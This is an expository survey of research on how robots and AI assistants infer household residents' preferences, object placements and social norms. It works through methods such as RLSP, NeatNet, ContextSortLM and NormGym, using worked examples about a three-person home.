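Working out who did something also requires knowing how each suspect behaves. *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) posed questions such as who turned on the laundry in a simulated home with two suspects. Solvers saw part of what both had done, and one solver, a search method, had learned a model of each suspect from thousands of earlier runs. Human participants did better than both that method and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its result is little evidence about current models. Knowing how each person behaves still matters, though, and an assistant on its first evening has no record of Ana's or Ben's past behaviour.

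Even if the assistant knew that all three residents put away their own shoes, it might have found three habits and no norm, because a reward function over the positions of shoes can't represent what the residents expect of one another. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), people who learned that two characters had bitten into the same burrito took it as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the characters badly wanted the burrito or would have had trouble getting a knife. A model with no representation of relationships couldn't infer intimacy from the same actions. For the same reason, an assistant can conclude that Carmen expects Ben to use the rack only if that expectation is among the hypotheses it considers.

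### One imagined resident

RLSP assumes that one person produced the scene. This assumption causes larger errors when residents disagree than when one of them does all the tidying. Suppose Ana and Ben cook on alternate evenings, and Ana washes her pans but Ben leaves his. An assistant that photographs the sink every night finds it clear half the time. Under the noisily rational model, a person who washes up half the time is indifferent to washing up. The assistant would therefore conclude that washing pans doesn't matter in this home, which is true of Ben but badly wrong about Ana. To avoid this, it has to record who cooked on which evening and test whether the residents differ.

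Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people. They would split the inferred reward into a task part, which covers what a person is currently trying to do, and a "frame" part, which covers what should stay as it is while they do it. The tasks would vary from person to person and everyone would share the frame. Carmen sews, Ben repairs bicycles, and neither breaks the vase. The robot could then act on the shared frame plus its own instructions and ignore everyone else's tasks:

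$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{frame}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ holds the weights that the instructions specify, and λ sets how much they count. The method would suit the shoes and the vase but not the pans, because it assumes that the residents agree on the frame. If it classed clean pans as frame, it would apply Ana's rule to Ben. If it classed them as one of Ana's tasks, the assistant would ignore her objection.

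The robot also needs to know how the world works and which features matter. A robot that didn't know that dust settles by itself might conclude that Carmen likes her ornaments dusty. If the reward could depend on anything, the best explanation of any scene would be that the person wants exactly that scene and nothing else. But a programmer who chooses the features by hand may leave out one that matters. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that people place objects to send messages, for example by leaving something on a seat to show that it is taken. If Ben hangs his jumper on a chair to save it while he fetches his dinner, a system with features only for where clothes are would infer that he likes jumpers on chairs.

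Prohibitions are as hard to detect from a photograph of a home as from residents' behaviour, and so are comforts that nobody had to work for. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did nothing to arrange. In a household, an example is Carmen's afternoons, which are quiet because her street is quiet. If the assistant started vacuuming at three o'clock, it would disturb a quiet that no resident had ever had to protect.

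### Scenes nobody would have chosen

Residents don't always have the home they want. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to learn from the room how clean he would like it to be. Lack of money has the same effect, so a torn sofa is poor evidence that a family doesn't mind having one. The thermostat at Ana's is at 18 °C. The reason could be thrift or mistaken politeness, but it could also simply be last winter's gas bill.

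The method can allow for this in principle, because it takes into account the effort and self-control a scene required. It would also need to include time, money and health as limits on what residents can do. A robot that leaves these out will conclude that residents don't want things they can't manage, most often in the homes with the least of all three.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make this weakness easier to see. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options that may never have been spelled out. Switching a robot off is a choice over letting it continue, and shoes lined up at an entrance are a choice over all the other ways the entrance could have looked. The probability of a scene *s* for someone with reward *r* is then

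$$P(s\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\bar r(s)\big)}{\sum_{s'}\exp\big(\beta\,\bar r(s')\big)}$$

where $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward of the pasts that end in *s*, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The sum in the denominator runs over the scenes they could have chosen. If it includes a home heated to 21 °C that the residents can't pay for, the assistant will read their poverty as a taste for cold rooms. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may get an unstated set of options wrong and learn worse rewards as a result.

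Jeon and colleagues' formula is similar to RLSP's but weaker for accidents. It treats a resident with no preferences as equally likely to end up with any scene. If the only options are an intact vase and a broken one, each has a probability of one half, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a careful resident can't exceed 2. RLSP reached 8 on the same invented figures because it took into account how easily careless people break things. However, Jeon and colleagues' version puts different kinds of evidence in one form. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, an assistant can multiply the probability of the shoes by the probability of a later correction.

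### The pull towards leaving things alone

RLSP infers a reward that makes the present scene likely, so the present scene usually scores very well and the robot's best action is often to do nothing. This is a sensible default in a home that people have arranged for themselves, but it can conflict with requests for help, because people mostly give instructions when they want something to change. If Carmen asks the assistant to clear the spare room, the inferred reward will penalize moving any of the boxes in it.

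In their experiments, Shah and colleagues added the two rewards, using the full inferred reward where the earlier formula has only the frame. The assistant leaves Carmen's boxes where they are if λ is small, but may throw out the photo albums along with the cardboard if λ is large. Shah and colleagues also tried building the instructions into the prior, which performed about the same, and they point out that this doesn't remove the conflict either.

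Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her. A variant of RLSP would help it choose when to ask. The variant produces many sets of weights that fit the scene, instead of a single best set, so the robot can pick out features that have similar weights in nearly all the sets but are missing from the instructions. They found the variant slower and noisier than the main method and did not pursue it.

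Alice's case is easy because she both gives the instructions and arranges the room. At Ana's, Ben might ask the assistant to move the shoe rack to the cellar, but Ana might be the one who keeps it full. Asking Ben whether he is sure would then mean checking with the wrong person. The assistant can't tell from the scene who wanted the rack where it is, so it can't tell that it should ask someone else.

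### Simulating backwards

Adding up every possible past is feasible for a room of a few dozen squares, but not for a house. Lindner and colleagues' method, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts instead. It learns two models that run in reverse, one to predict which action the person has just taken and the other to predict the state of the world before that action. The method simulates backwards from the observed state to a possible beginning, then forwards from there using its current estimate of the person's reward. The difference between the features in the two simulations is the gradient used to update that estimate. If the current estimate is that the person wants the vase broken, the backward simulation contains a whole vase and the forward simulation a broken one, so the update corrects the estimate.

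Deep RLSP also learns its features, using a neural network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers. It still needs a simulator of the environment. Lindner and colleagues first tested it on the gridworlds, keeping the hand-made features, and it succeeded wherever the original method had. They then tried it on simulated bodies. It learned to run from a single state of a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, scoring 4,591 against 13,236 for the runner it had observed. With ten states it scored 6,917. It also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from one state, though the cheetah sometimes fell over.

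A much cruder method, which rewarded states resembling the observed one without reconstructing the past, often did as well. It scored 6,466 on running forwards from one state and 12,443 on running backwards, where Deep RLSP scored 5,730. It failed on the balancing skill and on several of the gridworlds. Where it did well, this was partly because a cheetah's state includes the speed of every joint, so one snapshot already shows what the body is doing. A photograph of Ana's hall contains no speeds, which makes reconstructing the past both more necessary and harder in a home.

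Lindner and colleagues had trouble training the reverse models and could simulate only about ten steps into the past before errors piled up. They also wrote that many people jointly shape real environments, each constrained by the others, and that handling this would probably require new algorithms.

Later work greatly reduced the computation needed to search for possible pasts, at least on small problems. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique from computer graphics, where a program traces light backwards from the camera because most rays leaving a lamp never reach it. The method traces a person's path backwards from where they now stand, which avoids simulating many paths that never lead there. Lopez-Brau and colleagues' earlier method needed over 300,000 simulated paths per goal, while the new one needed about ten for results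 of similar quality. However, it still infers the goal of only one person, and a faster search doesn't change how much can be inferred about three residents from a full shoe rack.

### What current models make of a home

Recent work mostly combines the state of the home with other evidence. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), an agent receives a vague request such as "Prepare an apple", several recordings of past behaviour and a view of the current surroundings, and must work out which preference applies. Each recording may contain several regularities, so no single recording is enough to identify the preference. Other systems use past arrangements to learn where each object belongs, then tidy up accordingly.

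*Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether today's large models can infer a resident's interests from the objects in a home. The researchers placed simulated robots in six-room homes and gave them 24 ordinary requests, such as finding the keys. Objects scattered through the rooms together revealed one of the owner's interests. Some homes had items from Slytherin, a school house in the Harry Potter books, and others had football shirts that all had Ronaldo's number. The researchers also showed the models pictures of these objects without giving them any chores, and asked everyday questions, such as what to give the owner for a birthday. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model named the interest.

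| Model | One object, no chores | All objects, no chores | During chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 | 78 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11 | 67 | 20 |

The robots had at least one of the objects in view during at least 90% of the requests, so they could have noticed them. Some had picked up the information without mentioning it. When Rahman and colleagues asked the everyday questions after the chores, Gemini's answers drew on the owner's interest 80 percentage points more often than in matching houses with plain objects. Claude's answers showed no difference.

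Asking the robots to report any pattern they noticed raised Gemini's rate of naming the interest to 93%, while Claude's stayed at zero. The request also made all four models report more patterns that didn't exist. Claude did so in 79% of the houses where Rahman and colleagues had switched the patterns off, up from 33%.

A developer could therefore add a step, separate from the assistant's chores, in which it reviews what it has seen across several rooms and lists what the residents might care about. The prompt produced many false patterns, so each item should start as a hypothesis with a modest prior. Household norms will probably be harder to find than these interests, because a model's training data covers Harry Potter but not the order of the jars on Carmen's shelf. Each simulated house also had only one owner, whereas an assistant that saw a Slytherin scarf in Ana's hall would still have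 to find out which of the three residents it belonged to.

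## Learning where things belong from past arrangements

Most tidying systems predict where the next object should go by comparing several of a person's past arrangements with how other people arranged similar things. Unlike Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, they don't consider how a scene came about. Researchers have tried these systems on real people's arrangements, though mostly on arrangements made on a screen.

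An early version borrowed its method from film recommendations. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, surveyed over 1,200 people about sorting toys into boxes and groceries onto shelves. Each pair of objects got a rating from 0 (keep apart) to 1 (keep together), and the system predicted person *j*'s missing rating for pair *i* as

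$$\hat r_{ij}=\mu+b_i+b_j+\mathbf{s}_i^{T}\mathbf{t}_j$$

Here μ is the average rating, $b_i$ is higher for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, and $b_j$ is higher for people who tend to group things. The last term captures personal taste. It is the product of $\mathbf{t}_j$, a short list of numbers describing the person, and $\mathbf{s}_i$, a similar list for the pair, and it is large when the two match.

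### A vector for one person's taste

NeatNet, which Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, built on the same idea of a taste vector, predicts exact positions. It treats a scene as a graph in which every object is a node linked to every other. A node holds one list of numbers for what the object is and another for where it stands. The network learns how much each link matters, so the position of a fork can depend heavily on the plate. An encoder compresses the whole graph into a short vector *u*, and a decoder uses *u* and a list of objects to predict where this person would put them. Training minimises

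$$\lVert \hat p-p\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big]$$

The first term is the squared distance between predicted and actual positions, and the second keeps the vectors from spreading too far apart. Because *u* has so few dimensions, the network must learn preferences that explain many positions at once. For the dining table, for example, the vectors of left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

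Kapelyukh and Johns collected arrangements from 75 people, who each spent about five minutes in a simulator. They trained NeatNet on 67 of them and asked the other eight to rate its results from 0 to 10. When NeatNet re-tidied a scene the person had already arranged, it averaged 8.76, slightly above the 8.51 people gave their own arrangements. It scored higher because it corrected careless placing. With the taste vector set to zero, representing a neutral taste, the average fell to 3.63. When NeatNet arranged one set of abstract shapes after seeing how a person had arranged another, it scored 9.65, compared with 5.88 for copying a random person.

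Only eight people gave ratings, but the gap between 8.76 and 3.63 is large enough to suggest that people want their own arrangement rather than a generally tidy one.

### Objects with several acceptable places

People are less consistent than a single vector suggests. Someone may put the peanut butter on a different shelf each week and care only that it is near the bread. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, built a benchmark called PARSEC to test for this. 72 online workers each arranged six sets of objects in one setting, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet, producing 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object. Removing objects in different combinations turned these into 110,000 test problems, all based on arrangements by the same 72 people.

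Their own method, ContextSortLM, uses a language model in three steps. The model first writes rules for each arrangement it has seen. It then merges them into one structured list, in which an object can have several valid places. If the rules were only joined together, one could assign the jar to the top shelf and another to the bottom. Finally, the method represents the objects already on the shelves as lines of code with "pick" and "place" commands, and the model completes the code for the objects still to be placed.

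ContextSortLM put 59% of objects on the surface the person had chosen, compared with 53% for a method that summarised preferences in prose and 28% for NeatNet. The comparison puts NeatNet at a disadvantage because it had only about five people's data per setting to learn from, against 67 in its original test. The language model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current one may well do better.

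Ramachandruni and Chernova also asked 108 outsiders whether the predictions matched each person's preferences. In settings with mixed furniture, 61% judged ContextSortLM's arrangement a perfect match. With identical shelves, about 40% did, slightly fewer than for the prose method. The raters tolerated most variation but objected when something irrelevant took up an easily reached shelf. Unlike NeatNet's raters, who judged by their own preferences, these raters had to guess someone else's.

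### Reasons for a placement

A taste vector can't tell Ben why his mug has moved. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, a study accepted in December 2025, tried to explain placements by four constructs:

- spatial practicality, or putting things where they fit the room;
- habitual convenience, or keeping often-used things within reach;
- semantic coherence, or keeping together things that belong to the same task;
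- commonsense appropriateness, or putting things where most people would expect them.

In the study, 63 participants arranged kitchen and living-room objects on a screen and rated twelve statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". Four factors, which broadly matched the constructs, explained 61% of the variance in these ratings. This figure measures how closely the answers to the questionnaire were related, and is not evidence that the constructs explain 61% of the variation in where people put things.

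People who rated spatial practicality or semantic coherence one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being more satisfied with their arrangement. Habitual convenience had a smaller effect, and commonsense appropriateness had no clear one. Satisfaction also depended a lot on who was doing the rating. Each construct's model explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in satisfaction before allowing for stable differences between participants, and 70% to 77% afterwards.

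The participants also disagreed a great deal about placement. Their layouts had an average similarity of 0.27, where 1 means identical, so two people agreed on roughly four objects in ten (about five in the kitchen and between three and four in the living room).

Fashae and colleagues then turned the constructs into scores and had a planner maximise their sum, weighted by a participant's ratings. They tested it on four participants chosen for their different priorities. The planner matched 80% and 90% of placements in the two kitchens, and 40% and 60% in the two living rooms. The 40% is barely better than the result of copying a stranger's living room. In both living rooms, the planner put a throw pillow in the decorative bowl.

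The weights are still useful because an assistant could put them into words that both residents could confirm or correct, such as "Ana keeps things with what they're used for, and Ben keeps what he uses most at the front." However, some participants said that other people influenced where they put things, which none of the four constructs covers. That influence is likely to matter more in a home of three.

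### Declining to place an object

The systems described so far place every object they are given. But a robot tidying Ana's kitchen will also come across Carmen's reading glasses, which may not belong on any shelf. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) presents APOLLO, a system that can leave an object unplaced. A small model trained only on one user's arrangements assigns a probability to each surface and to "unplaced". If the two most probable options are nearly tied, APOLLO passes the object to a language model.

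They tested it on 30 invented users. A language model had generated the users' arrangements from ten profiles, such as "keep everything within low reach". The table gives the percentage of objects each method handled correctly, averaged over the profiles.

| Method | Objects that belonged somewhere | Objects to leave out | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Small personal model | 17 | 56 | 38 |
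| APOLLO | 25 | 47 | 39 |

A robot that never moved anything would score 100% in the second column, so the small model's 56% partly reflects how often it leaves things unplaced. APOLLO gives a better balance, but it still misplaced or left out three in four of the objects that belonged somewhere. When it is uncertain, it also consults another model, even though a resident nearby might know the answer.

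Earlier systems mostly assumed that objects already on the shelves were in the right place. But people sometimes misplace things, such as by leaving a coffee mug in the fridge, and Ramachandruni and Chernova report that ContextSortLM can treat such a mistake as a preference. Collin and Ayub therefore misplaced one of five visible objects, or two of ten, before asking the systems to continue arranging. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, but they misplaced objects only in the current scene and left the past arrangements correct.

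Random slips are also easier to handle than consistent differences between residents. If Ben puts the frying pan on the bottom shelf every time he cooks, a system that has learned Ana's order will treat this as an error and keep correcting him.

### One shelf, two orders

Suppose Ana and Ben share a kitchen shelf 80 cm long. Ana keeps the oil 10 cm from the left end and the coffee 70 cm from it. Ben keeps them the other way around. Each restores their own order after cooking, so half of the assistant's pictures show Ana's order and half show Ben's.

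NeatNet computes a vector from each picture and averages them, because it assumes that one person made all the arrangements. To see what happens, shrink the vector to a single number *u*, equal to −1 for Ana's order and +1 for Ben's, and use a very simple decoder:

$$\text{oil}=40+30u,\qquad \text{coffee}=40-30u$$

The average of *u* is 0, so the assistant tries to put both the oil and the coffee at 40 cm. Neither resident keeps anything there, and the two containers can't stand in the same spot. If three quarters of the pictures showed Ana's order, the average would be −0.5. The oil would then go to 25 cm and the coffee to 55 cm, where neither resident keeps them.

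The training objective pulls the same way. If the assistant has to predict one position *x* for the oil, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(x-10)^2+\tfrac12(x-70)^2$$

The mean squared error is 900 at 40 cm but 1,800 at either 10 or 70 cm. By this measure, 40 cm is the best of the three positions, even though it is always wrong and each of the others is right half the time.

NeatNet's real decoder is more complicated, so the blend might look tidy, but it would still suit someone whose taste falls between Ana's and Ben's. People rated the neutral arrangement only 3.63, so Ana and Ben might not like the blend either.

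Language-model methods fail in a different way. ContextSortLM would probably list both ends of the shelf as valid for both objects, as if one flexible person lived there. If the oil were already at Ana's end, it might sensibly follow her order. If the shelf were empty, it would have no information showing that each placement is right for only one resident.

A system that learns from feedback could favor one resident over another. The system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) keeps written rules about "the user" and accepts a revision only if it does at least as well as the current rules on the decisions judged since the last change. If Ana had judged thirty of those decisions about the shelf and Ben ten, a revision that simply switched from Ana's order to Ben's would fail this check because Ana had given more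 feedback.

### Whose arrangement, whose mug

One remedy is a separate taste vector for each zone of the home. This would suit Carmen's sewing table and Ben's workbench, where one person decides, but it wouldn't help with the shelf. For that, the assistant needs a vector $u_r$ for each resident *r*, and an estimate $\pi_{rz}$ of how often that resident arranges zone *z*:

$$p(x\mid z)=\sum_r \pi_{rz}\,p(x\mid u_r)$$

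For the oil, this gives one peak at 10 cm and another at 70 cm, with almost nothing at 40 cm. The assistant can now detect that there are two orders, but it still has to decide whose to follow.

Such a model needs a record of who made each arrangement, which a photograph of the shelf doesn't provide. It also needs enough arrangements from each resident. ContextSortLM used five earlier arrangements per person, so at that rate three residents would have to supply fifteen. Even then, the assistant would learn only what each resident prefers. To find out whether Ana expects Ben to keep to her order, it would have to see how she reacts when he doesn't.

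A robot can partly work out where things belong by recording who handles them. In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a robot uses such records to label an object as one person's, shared or unknown. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence of ownership than standing near it. On an invented log of a day in an office, the system answered every ownership question correctly, compared with a third when it couldn't use the handling records. But it uses ownership to find objects, not to put them away. It would label the oil at Ana's as shared, which is correct but doesn't determine where the oil goes.

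A robot can also ask. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built smart glasses that let a robot see what the wearer is handling and ask about it. The system first lists tasks the robot might later do with the object and works out which personal facts would change its choices. For a cup, these might be who owns it, what they drink from it and whether others may use it. The system drops questions it already has answers to, scores each of the rest from 0 to 2 for relevance to the current activity and 0 to 2 for usefulness, multiplies the two scores, and asks the question with the highest result.

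Eighteen people tried the glasses while tidying in a simulated home. On a seven-point scale, they rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at 2.72 with EgoAsk and 4.67 when they had to volunteer the information. Eleven preferred EgoAsk to volunteering information or answering questions afterwards, although some found it interrupted them. One participant said that an object's use and usual place were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own".

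The participants only pretended to own the objects, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether the robot learned correct facts. EgoAsk stores each fact with the person it concerns, which a per-resident model would need. But if Ben is wearing the glasses when he picks up Carmen's mug, the robot will ask Ben about it, and his answer may be a guess. A robot can also learn about ownership from residents' rebukes, which come from the person who minds.

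Other studies have included more than one user, but none learned from arrangements by people who live together. *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) assigned two users different places for eight objects, but its robot served them in separate runs. *PersONAL* (2025) has scenes with several owners, but its agent is told who owns what and only has to find things. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several users to future work. There seems to be no published test of a tidying model with separate preferences for each resident. A first test would be cheap to run, because couples could each arrange the same shelf in a simulator like NeatNet's and then rate the arrangements the model produces for them and for their partner.

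## Inferring norms from behaviour and reactions to breaches

In Ana's household, nobody starts eating dinner until Carmen has sat down. An assistant could watch this for ten evenings and still not know whether the others feel they owe it to her to wait, or whether she just gets to the table before the soup is cool enough to eat.

The two explanations imply different reactions when Ben gets home hungry and picks up his spoon while Carmen is still looking for her glasses. If waiting is only a habit, nobody has a reason to mind, but if it is a norm, Ana may well say "Ben" in a reproachful voice.

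### Ten dinners and a breach

Suppose the assistant gives the norm a prior of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. (All the figures about this dinner table are invented.) Residents wait on 95% of evenings if there is a norm and on 70% if there is only a habit, so each evening of waiting multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After ten such evenings the odds are

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{10}\approx 2.4$$

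which is a probability of about 0.70.

The assistant's apparent gain from watching depends entirely on its guess that people keep habits less faithfully than norms. Some habits are extremely regular, such as Ben's coffee at the kitchen window, which he hasn't missed in months. If the residents would wait on 95% of evenings out of habit too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the assistant would still assign a probability of 0.1 to the norm after a thousand dinners.

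Now Ben starts early. Suppose that if there is a norm, somebody rebukes 30% of breaches. If there isn't one, somebody still rebukes Ben 2% of the time when he starts early, because Ana may be cross with him about something else. The assistant multiplies the odds that the norm exists by one ratio for the breach and another for the reaction.

| What the assistant sees after the ten evenings | Ratio for the breach | Ratio for the reaction | Probability of a norm |
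|---|---|---|---|
| A breach, but not what followed | 0.05/0.30 | none | 0.28 |
| A breach and a rebuke | 0.05/0.30 | 0.30/0.02 | 0.85 |
| A breach and no rebuke | 0.05/0.30 | 0.70/0.98 | 0.22 |

The rebuke multiplies the odds by 15, nearly as much as nine evenings of waiting, and this factor doesn't depend on how regular the habit is. Silence is much weaker evidence, because people who hold a norm still let most breaches pass. The breach itself lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.28, and the missing rebuke lowers it only a little further, to 0.22.

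People infer norms from both breaches and the reactions to them. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, told 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the breach, but raised their estimate if a bystander asked the person to put it right. A model that explained behaviour by norms alone matched their answers poorly (correlations of 0.38 and 0.46), while models that also included each person's own wishes reached 0.83 to 0.98. Many participants were already sure of these norms, so the study is a weak test of how people learn unfamiliar ones.

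The same kind of calculation can work on real records if there are enough of them. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, compared each of 1,640 candidate norms with the hypothesis of no norm, using 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of governments. They counted expressions of disapproval, rejections and reduced relations as sanctions. Their model with norms fitted the news reports significantly better than one based only on how often events follow each other. But governments leave far more data than a household does, and they tend to announce their disapproval.

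### Acts that cost something

A home has many norms at once, and nobody gives the assistant a list to test. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, had a program generate the list. Their simulated agents ate apples, had territories and could clean a river, and the program combined a small vocabulary of conditions and thresholds into 68 candidate norms. Three experienced agents followed five of these, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them and updated its belief in each candidate norm ν separately:

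$$P(\nu\mid h,s,a)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\,P(\nu)$$

Here *h* is what has happened so far, *s* is the current state, *a* is what the other agents have just done, and π is the probability that they would do it if ν held. The newcomer finds π by planning for each agent as if ν were the only norm and assuming that better actions are more likely, much as Reward Learning by Simulating the Past does with Alice. An agent that walks past ripe apples on someone else's land gives up a reward, so a norm against taking them becomes more probable.

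The method assumes that all the agents know and follow one shared set of norms, so the newcomer can pool everything it sees without working out what each agent believes. In Ana's household this assumption would mislead the newcomer, because every pan Ben left to soak would count as evidence that nobody there holds the rule, even though Ana does.

After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the five real norms with at least 95% confidence. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, and when the experienced agents followed a single norm, the figure was 6%. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, since an agent that cleans at 30% dirt also seems to obey a rule to clean at 40%. Others were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river never got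 that dirty because the cleaner kept it clean. In a home, an assistant might wrongly conclude that nobody may cook while the bin is overflowing, because Ana always empties it first.

The newcomer also missed a norm that was hard to follow. A farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner. When farmers failed to pay, the newcomer often inferred that they had no such duty, and its average confidence in the norm was 0.4. Ben's pans could mislead an assistant in the same way if he worked late shifts.

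None of these agents ever sanctioned another. Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions to future work, partly because a designer can build a machine to comply without them. But sanctions are also evidence, and a few rebukes would have helped to separate real norms from coincidental patterns of behaviour. In another of their experiments, three learners who started with no norms in common converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. An assistant could create a norm in a similar way if it began to enforce a coincidental pattern and the residents went along with it.

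### The route nobody takes

Prohibitions are hard to learn by watching, but they are easier to detect if the assistant knows what people were trying to do. Suppose the shortest way from the kitchen to the garden is through Carmen's sewing room, yet everyone goes through the hall. The detour suggests that people are avoiding the room.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes an algorithm for inferring norms from behaviour. It needs a plan library, which lists the ways people can achieve each goal. The program matches a person's actions to a plan to identify their goal, then finds the other plans that would have reached that goal from the same starting point. It treats anything the person did as permitted and possibly obligatory, and anything that appears only in the other plans as possibly forbidden. With each new observation, it removes any candidate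 prohibition that someone has broken and any candidate obligation that someone has skipped.

The basic version assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm. If Ben cut through the sewing room with a hot pan even once, the program would permanently drop the prohibition. A second version counts how often residents follow the norm and how often they break it. If they avoided the room on 18 trips and crossed it on two, the ratio is 9, and the program keeps the prohibition as long as the ratio is above a threshold set by the developer.

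There is little evidence of how well this works. Oren and Meneguzzi published no detailed evaluation, but they mention an unpublished trial on a simulated road network. The program found the norms when every driver complied, but it also produced many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys. The method also ignores that some routes take more effort than others, so if residents avoided the sewing-room door because it stuck, the method would treat this as evidence of a prohibition. Writing a plan library for a whole home would once have been a large job. A current language model could probably list other ways to the garden on request, which makes the idea more practical than it was in 2020.

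### Corrections to the robot itself

An assistant can also learn from being stopped. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, give the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug is Casey's, that it should leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Their robot stored these as a probability for each possible owner, permissions for single objects, and general rules such as "don't throw away anything that has an owner".

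Once the robot has a rule, it can reason back from a correction to an owner:

$$P(\text{owned}\mid\text{forbidden})=\frac{P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{owned})\,P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that a mug has an owner, and its only rule is the one about throwing owned things away. If someone forbids it to throw the mug out, it becomes certain that the mug has an owner. But suppose Carmen also rescues one in ten ownerless things because they might come in handy. Then the right answer is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 87%. (These figures are invented too.)

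A correction can also mean that the robot is missing a rule. In a rough test for this by Tan and colleagues, the robot kept its rules and revised its beliefs about owners unless more than 10% of the permissions people had given it contradicted the rules.

In a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, a robot had to learn three rules, one of which was about colour. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. When the robot knew all the owners and had a permission for every block, its learned rules were 99.5% accurate. When it was uncertain about the owners and had permissions for a quarter of the blocks, they were 76% accurate, compared with 58% for assuming that everything is allowed.

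In a further test, the robot had to collect or throw away every block it was allowed to, and got a correction after each error. It made about 6.3 mistakes per run in both tasks. A robot that learned nothing would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away, so learning helped much more in the task where mistakes would otherwise have been more common.

Tan and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, a Baxter. It refused one person's request to throw away an object that belonged to another, but complied when the requester claimed the object as their own. With such a robot at Ana's, Ben could get rid of Carmen's old radio just by saying it was his. The robot learned rules only for its own actions, so it would not learn from "Don't open my post" whether Ben may open it.

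### NormGym

General-purpose models can now attempt this kind of learning without a purpose-built rule learner. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 arbitrary norms, such as moving only on even-numbered turns, queueing in a zigzag or leaving by the left door. Researchers call these "silly rules". Nobody would be worse off without them, but communities enforce them as seriously as any others. NormAct tested norms that models already knew, but a model can't have read about these and has to learn them from the agents around it. Homes have silly rules too, and an assistant couldn't work out from general knowledge that soup has to wait for Carmen but pudding doesn't.

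In each test, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. Breaking the norm is always physically possible, and a red X immediately appears on any agent that does so. For 200 steps, the newcomer runs errands, watches the others and writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then gets new tasks in scenes where the shortest route breaks the norm, and it can no longer change what it wrote. Joint success means finishing the task without breaking the norm.

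| Newcomer | Goals reached (%) | Joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| Best person on each norm | 100.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol could mostly follow a norm once it knew it, so the hard part was discovering the norm. Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, and the human figure counts only the best performance on each norm. It shows that people can learn these norms, but an average person would have scored lower. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

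The models improved their beliefs most after being sanctioned themselves, less after seeing someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, and dropped it only when it got a red X itself. Most of the human participants reported learning by watching others, or by both watching others and making their own mistakes.

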